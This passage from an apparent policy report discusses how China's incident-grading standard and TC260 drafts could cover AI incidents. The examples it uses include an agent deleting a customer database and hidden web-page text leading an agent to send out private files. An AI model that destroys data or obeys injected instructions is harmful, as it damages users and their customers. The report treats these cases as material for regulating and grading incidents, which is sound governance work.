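Legal risk may also force the company to write two versions of its report. A report to the AI Office is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the final Chinese report must cover who was responsible. China's Data Security Law requires approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. It's unclear whether the AI Office counts as such a body, so the company might need advice from Chinese regulators before sending it server logs.

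In China, a company that quickly reduces the harm may receive a lighter penalty, so it has a reason to patch or retrain the model at once. But once Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to a high-risk system, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. The company can suspend the agent immediately, but it should save a copy of the model, its settings and its logs before changing anything.

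## What changes would let the standard cover AI incidents?

Drafters could add AI sub-categories to the standard's existing ten categories, add grading factors such as deaths, rate hazards on a second scale, or write a separate standard for AI incidents. Adding sub-categories would be easiest, but it would not change any incident's grade. A separate standard could cover the most, but many incidents would then need a grade under each standard. TC260 has published a great deal on AI since 2025, but none of its publicly listed projects is a standard for grading AI incidents.

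Changing GB/T 20986 would not change what companies must report unless the CAC also amended its own grading guide.

### New AI sub-categories

For this design, drafters would change only the lists of sub-categories and the annex of codes. The definition of an incident, the three grading factors and the four levels would stay the same. The 2023 revision added ransomware and data poisoning in this way. Possible AI additions include:

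| Existing category | Possible sub-category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | Model malfunction | An agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer database. |
| Network attacks | Manipulation of a model's input | Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send out private files. |
| Information content | Harmful AI output | A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself. |
| Hidden dangers | Dangerous capability | Testers find that a model can write working attack code. |

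A regulator could then count how often agents destroy data, which the present "data loss" code does not reveal.

However, AI can play a part in almost any kind of incident. An intrusion by an AI agent can still be classified as an intrusion, and a deepfake scam as a scam. Adding an AI version of each of the 76 sub-categories would double the list. It would be simpler to keep the existing codes and add a tag for AI's role: source, tool, target, none or not yet known. The delivery company whose agent deleted its database would report "data loss" with the tag "source". If a company knew that an intruder had used AI to steal its data, it would report "data theft" with the tag "tool".

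Other organisations have also added AI to an existing scheme. Microsoft derived its severity table for AI vulnerabilities from the ratings it already used for other software. The *AIインシデントレスポンス・アプローチブック* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute extends ordinary IT incident response to AI. The institute argues that incidents are harder to prevent when systems are opaque and autonomous, so companies need to see what a system is doing and isolate the faulty part quickly.

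Sub-categories or tags would barely increase the reporting burden, because the same incidents would reach Level 3 as before. For the same reason, they would not improve how severity is graded. A death after conversations with a chatbot would still be Level 4, if it counted as an incident at all, and the cancelled grid command would still have no meaningful grade.

### Deaths, injuries, reversibility and autonomy

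Drafters would have to rewrite the grading clause to add grading factors. They would also need to change the definition of an incident to include harm to a person even when the network, its data and its applications are intact.

Suppose they add a step *h* for harm to people, from 1 (worst) to 4. The 2007 rule then becomes

grade = min(*s*, *i* + *l* − 1, *h*, 4)

where *s* is still the social effect, *i* the importance of the system and *l* the loss. Harm to people could make a grade more severe but never milder.

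The drafters would have to decide how many deaths each level requires. On China's workplace accident scale, an accident becomes "relatively major" at three deaths. If the drafters copied that threshold, an incident with a single death would stay at Level 4, and most lawyers would still think it exempt from reporting. If one death were enough for Level 3, the operator would have to report the incident within hours.

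Reversibility is also useful for judging harm, since a backup can undo a deletion but not a leak. An Australian government guide to AI risks, the *Risk consequence guidance table*, rates harm to the accessibility of public services as "minor" if it is limited and reversible. Chinese drafters could include reversibility in the descriptions of loss without making it a separate factor.

Autonomy is a poor measure of an incident's severity. If an agent and a careless employee delete the same database, the customers suffer equally. Autonomy matters more for judging what the agent might do next, so it belongs in the incident record and in the application's risk grade.

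Each extra factor also gives graders another chance to disagree. If two graders agree on each of four independent judgements 90% of the time, they agree on all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Some of those disagreements would change the final grade a lot, and others not at all.

### How two graders might disagree

In the health chatbot example, the chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller. Four users become seriously ill and recover. A fifth, who already had liver disease, dies. The company loses little money and there is no public disturbance.

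A revised standard could, for example, put an incident at Level 3 if it causes one death or ten serious injuries. Graders would then raise it by one level if the harm is irreversible and by another if the AI acted without human approval.

| Question | Provincial official | Company lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot contribute to the death? | Yes, the dose was especially dangerous for this user. Level 3 | Nobody has shown that it did, and four injuries are too few. Level 4 |
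| Was the harm irreversible? | Yes, a user died. Level 2 | No, the other four recovered. Level 4 |
| Did the AI act without human approval? | Yes, nobody checked its answers. Level 1 | No, the users decided to take the pills. Level 4 |

The official and the lawyer have the same facts but rate the incident three levels apart. The official expects a report within four hours, and the lawyer advises the company not to send one.

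Much of this gap comes from bad drafting. Death is always irreversible, so the official counted it twice, and "acted" is ambiguous for a system that only gives advice. Without those two adjustments, the graders would be at Level 3 and Level 4. They would still disagree about the cause of death, but drafters could reduce that disagreement by specifying how much evidence of causation a grader needs. Under the EU's rule for high-risk systems, a provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a link. If China had a similar rule, the lawyer would probably have to accept Level 3 too.

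TC260 could look for such problems before publication by giving the same written cases to several regulators and companies and comparing their grades.

### A second scale for hazards

Drafters could add a separate scale for AI hazards and near misses without changing the incident grades. They would define both terms, then rate each case by its worst plausible outcome and the number of independent safeguards left, as the nuclear industry does. They could also move the "hidden dangers" category to this scale, so that an unexploited flaw would no longer count as an incident.

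Some academic work in China supports looking further ahead. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, argues that research on AI safety neglects the future effects of harmful outcomes. Weng, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup safeguards. This case for considering potential harm is theoretical, and doesn't show that graders could rate such harm consistently.

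TC260's July 2026 draft on grading AI applications could make the rating easier. Under the draft, operators assess the probability and severity of an application's risks, so a power company would already have an estimate of how much damage its agent could do. After a near miss, it would mainly need to count the remaining safeguards.

The scale would suit dangerous capabilities less well, because a test that reveals one is not an accident that a safeguard stopped. An assessor could still ask what would prevent the model from causing serious harm. Access controls may count as a safeguard for a hosted model, but a downloadable model has no equivalent.

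Reporting every near miss would be a heavy burden. In the earlier example, 10,000 companies produced 520,000 reports a year. The standard could instead require companies to report only near misses that could have led to a Level 1 or 2 incident and had at most one safeguard left. If one near miss in 1,000 met both conditions, companies would file 520 reports a year. They would keep their own records of the rest.

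The reporting measures don't cover events without harm, so the CAC would need a new rule to make reporting them compulsory. It could start with voluntary reports that carry no penalty.

### A standalone AI incident standard

A standalone standard would leave GB/T 20986 unchanged. It could begin its definition of an incident with AI's involvement instead of damage to a network, and it could place duties on model developers as well as the operators of damaged systems. It could also include rules for combining many small harms from the same model.

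The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents is a precedent, though it keeps the four familiar levels.

CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that tested the fifteen coding models, provided evidence for a separate standard in a January 2026 report on AI safety governance. CAICT found that the industry had no agreed standard for discovering, reporting, assessing and repairing AI risks, and no shared platform for information about them. Some risks kept spreading because companies assessed them late or repaired them incompletely. CAICT also doubted that companies' existing systems for managing information, network and data security would suit AI.

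The main drawback would be duplication. If an AI agent at a telecoms company leaked 1.2 million people's records, the company might have to grade the leak as a cybersecurity incident, a data security incident and an AI incident, with four hours to send its first report. Drafters could avoid some of this duplication by accepting the existing grade for damage to networks and data, and adding new criteria only for other harms.

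There could also be a dispute over who writes it, since the industry ministry has its own AI standards committee.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Coverage | Consistency between graders | Reporting burden | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sub-categories or tags | Records AI's role in existing incidents; little help with chatbot deaths or near misses | Grades unchanged; some disputes over AI's role | Almost none | Good; TC260 could begin with a practice guide |
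| Extra grading factors | Adds deaths and injuries, but not hazards | Good for counting deaths, worse for causation and autonomy | More reports at Level 3 and above | The CAC would have to amend its definition and grading guide |
| Hazard scale | Near misses and some dangerous capabilities | Depends on agreeing which safeguards are independent | Heavy without a cut-off | No present duty to report |
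| Standalone standard | Potentially everything | Unknown until graders try it | Heaviest if companies must grade incidents twice | Needs a new rule to become binding |

The first three designs work well together. Tags are a natural first step, because they take little effort to add and would show how often AI is involved. Adding deaths and injuries as grading criteria would do more to correct the grades. A hazard scale could begin in one industry, such as electricity, where companies already know their safeguards well.

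The case for a standalone standard becomes stronger if the CAC wants reports from developers as well as from whoever runs the damaged network.

### What TC260 is working on

In August 2024, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen said China would develop standards for AI safety testing and emergency response, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.

TC260 followed in January 2025 with a draft plan for its AI standards, the AI Safety Standards System, and took comments until 21 February. SESEC (2025) counted sixteen published documents in it and eight in development. One of the eight was an implementation guideline, most likely the generative AI guide first drafted in December 2024. Concordia AI also found plans for standards on loss of control, agents and safety guardrails. Neither account mentions a standard for classifying AI incidents.

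**The January 2026 draft.** TC260's draft guidelines on AI application security cover an application's whole life, from planning to retirement. They tell organisations in any industry to consult the generative AI guide when they write an emergency plan. This would extend the guide's use well beyond public chatbots, for example to robots. The draft also recommends:

- an emergency shutdown or a switch to a backup system after a major incident;
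- a stop control that people can easily operate by hand, if the AI interacts with them physically;
- records of important decisions, such as the choice of model and data, so that investigators can trace responsibility.

Another clause in the draft, on deaths and injuries, encourages companies to arrange unconditional relief in advance and provide it immediately after a major accident, because responsibility for AI accidents is hard to establish. TC260 thus recognises that AI can seriously injure people.

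But the draft does not define a "major" incident or list GB/T 20986 among its references. A company would have to borrow a definition from the generative AI guide or decide for itself when an incident is serious enough for a shutdown.

The July 2026 draft of a proposed national standard, "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application Security", grades AI applications rather than incidents. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026), users classify an application by its setting, its task and its capabilities, including autonomy, then assign it the strictest of five levels that fits. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. Drafters could reuse this list to extend the incident standard, which covers a much narrower range of harms.

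The closing date for comments is uncertain. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) both give 13 September 2027, which would mean a fourteen-month consultation. The year is probably a mistake. TC260 released the draft on 15 July 2026, and a deadline of 13 September 2026 would allow 60 days for comments, as TC260 did for two drafts on incident management.

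The GB/T 20985 family of standards covers how organisations manage incidents. In spring 2025, TC260 consulted on a replacement for the 2017 part on principles and processes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on cybersecurity incident management standard* (2025), the replacement would add terms, make documentation stricter and align more closely with a 2023 international standard. Digital Policy Alert also reports that a companion part on planning and preparation includes requirements for classification and reporting.

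The part on coordination may be the most relevant to AI. If thirty services use the same faulty model, their operators and the developer need a way to work together. USITO (2026), a trade body for American technology companies in China, reports that TC260 opened this part for comment from 26 August to 25 October 2026. However, the published summaries of these drafts don't mention AI. TC260 may also need to update the generative AI guide, because the guide's management measures follow the 2017 text.

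In spring 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI security, WG9. The meeting agenda that SESEC (2026) published lists projects on agents, code generation, human-like chatbots, minors and the detection of AI-generated content, but none on classifying incidents. WG9 met again in May and discussed sixteen proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The subjects of some of these are not public, so an incident project could be among them.

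One WG9 project, a mandatory standard for AI agents, would at least improve the evidence about incidents. The CAC proposed the standard, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) lists requirements for keeping logs, monitoring agents, blocking abnormal behaviour and shutting agents down in an emergency. Good logs would help investigators tell a misread instruction from an attack. Some participants object that the technology is immature and that the definition of an agent is still unclear.

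### How a practice guide becomes a legal duty

If a practice guide proves useful, a TC260 working group can turn it into a draft national standard and invite public comments. The final standard may be mandatory, or it may be recommended and become binding later if a law or regulation refers to it.

Labelling AI-generated content went from guidance to a legal duty in about two years. TC260 published a practice guide on labelling in August 2023. In September 2024 the CAC proposed rules that went further, adding duties for platforms that distribute the content, according to Concordia AI. The final rules and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, both took effect on 1 September 2025. In its January 2026 draft, TC260 tells providers to comply with both.

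Accident classification standards can also become mandatory. A draft of GB 6441, which covers the classification and coding of workplace accidents, would replace a recommended standard from 1986 with a mandatory one.

Not every guide becomes a national standard. The February 2024 document on generative AI services became a recommended national standard after fourteen months. At that pace, the September 2025 generative AI guide would have become one in November 2026, but there is no public sign of a draft standard.

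A recommended standard can also influence companies without becoming law. According to China Briefing, regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding rules, and state-owned enterprises may require suppliers to meet them. For incident grades, though, the CAC could add deaths, injuries and AI's role to the grading guide that operators must already use, without waiting for TC260 to revise GB/T 20986.

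TC260's broader frameworks may give early notice of such changes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that one of them, the AI Safety Governance Framework, could preview future technical standards and possibly regulations, so the appendices on agents and risk grading in its September 2026 version are worth watching.

### Late texts and outside review

CSET criticises TC260's late publication of full texts as a step backward in transparency. The standard on generative AI services dates from April 2025, but China didn't publicise it until two months later. As of 19 December 2025, CSET had not seen a public full text of either of two other standards from April, on data labelling and training data.

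The delays matter because drafts can change a great deal, as the CAC's outage thresholds did. An outside researcher with only a draft of a new AI incident standard could apply it correctly to a case and still get the official grade wrong. Without the final text, people who commented on the draft also could not check whether the drafters had accepted their suggestions.

According to SESEC, WG9's 89 member organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. These companies can object to a proposed threshold while the group is still discussing it, but independent researchers and victims' groups usually have to wait for a public consultation.

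Access for foreign readers shows signs of improving. WG9's spring 2026 agenda included a translation of the training data standard that CSET had been unable to find. Publishing the final text of an incident standard early would be especially useful if TC260 also released worked examples with their official grades, because outsiders could then grade the same cases and see where their grades differed.
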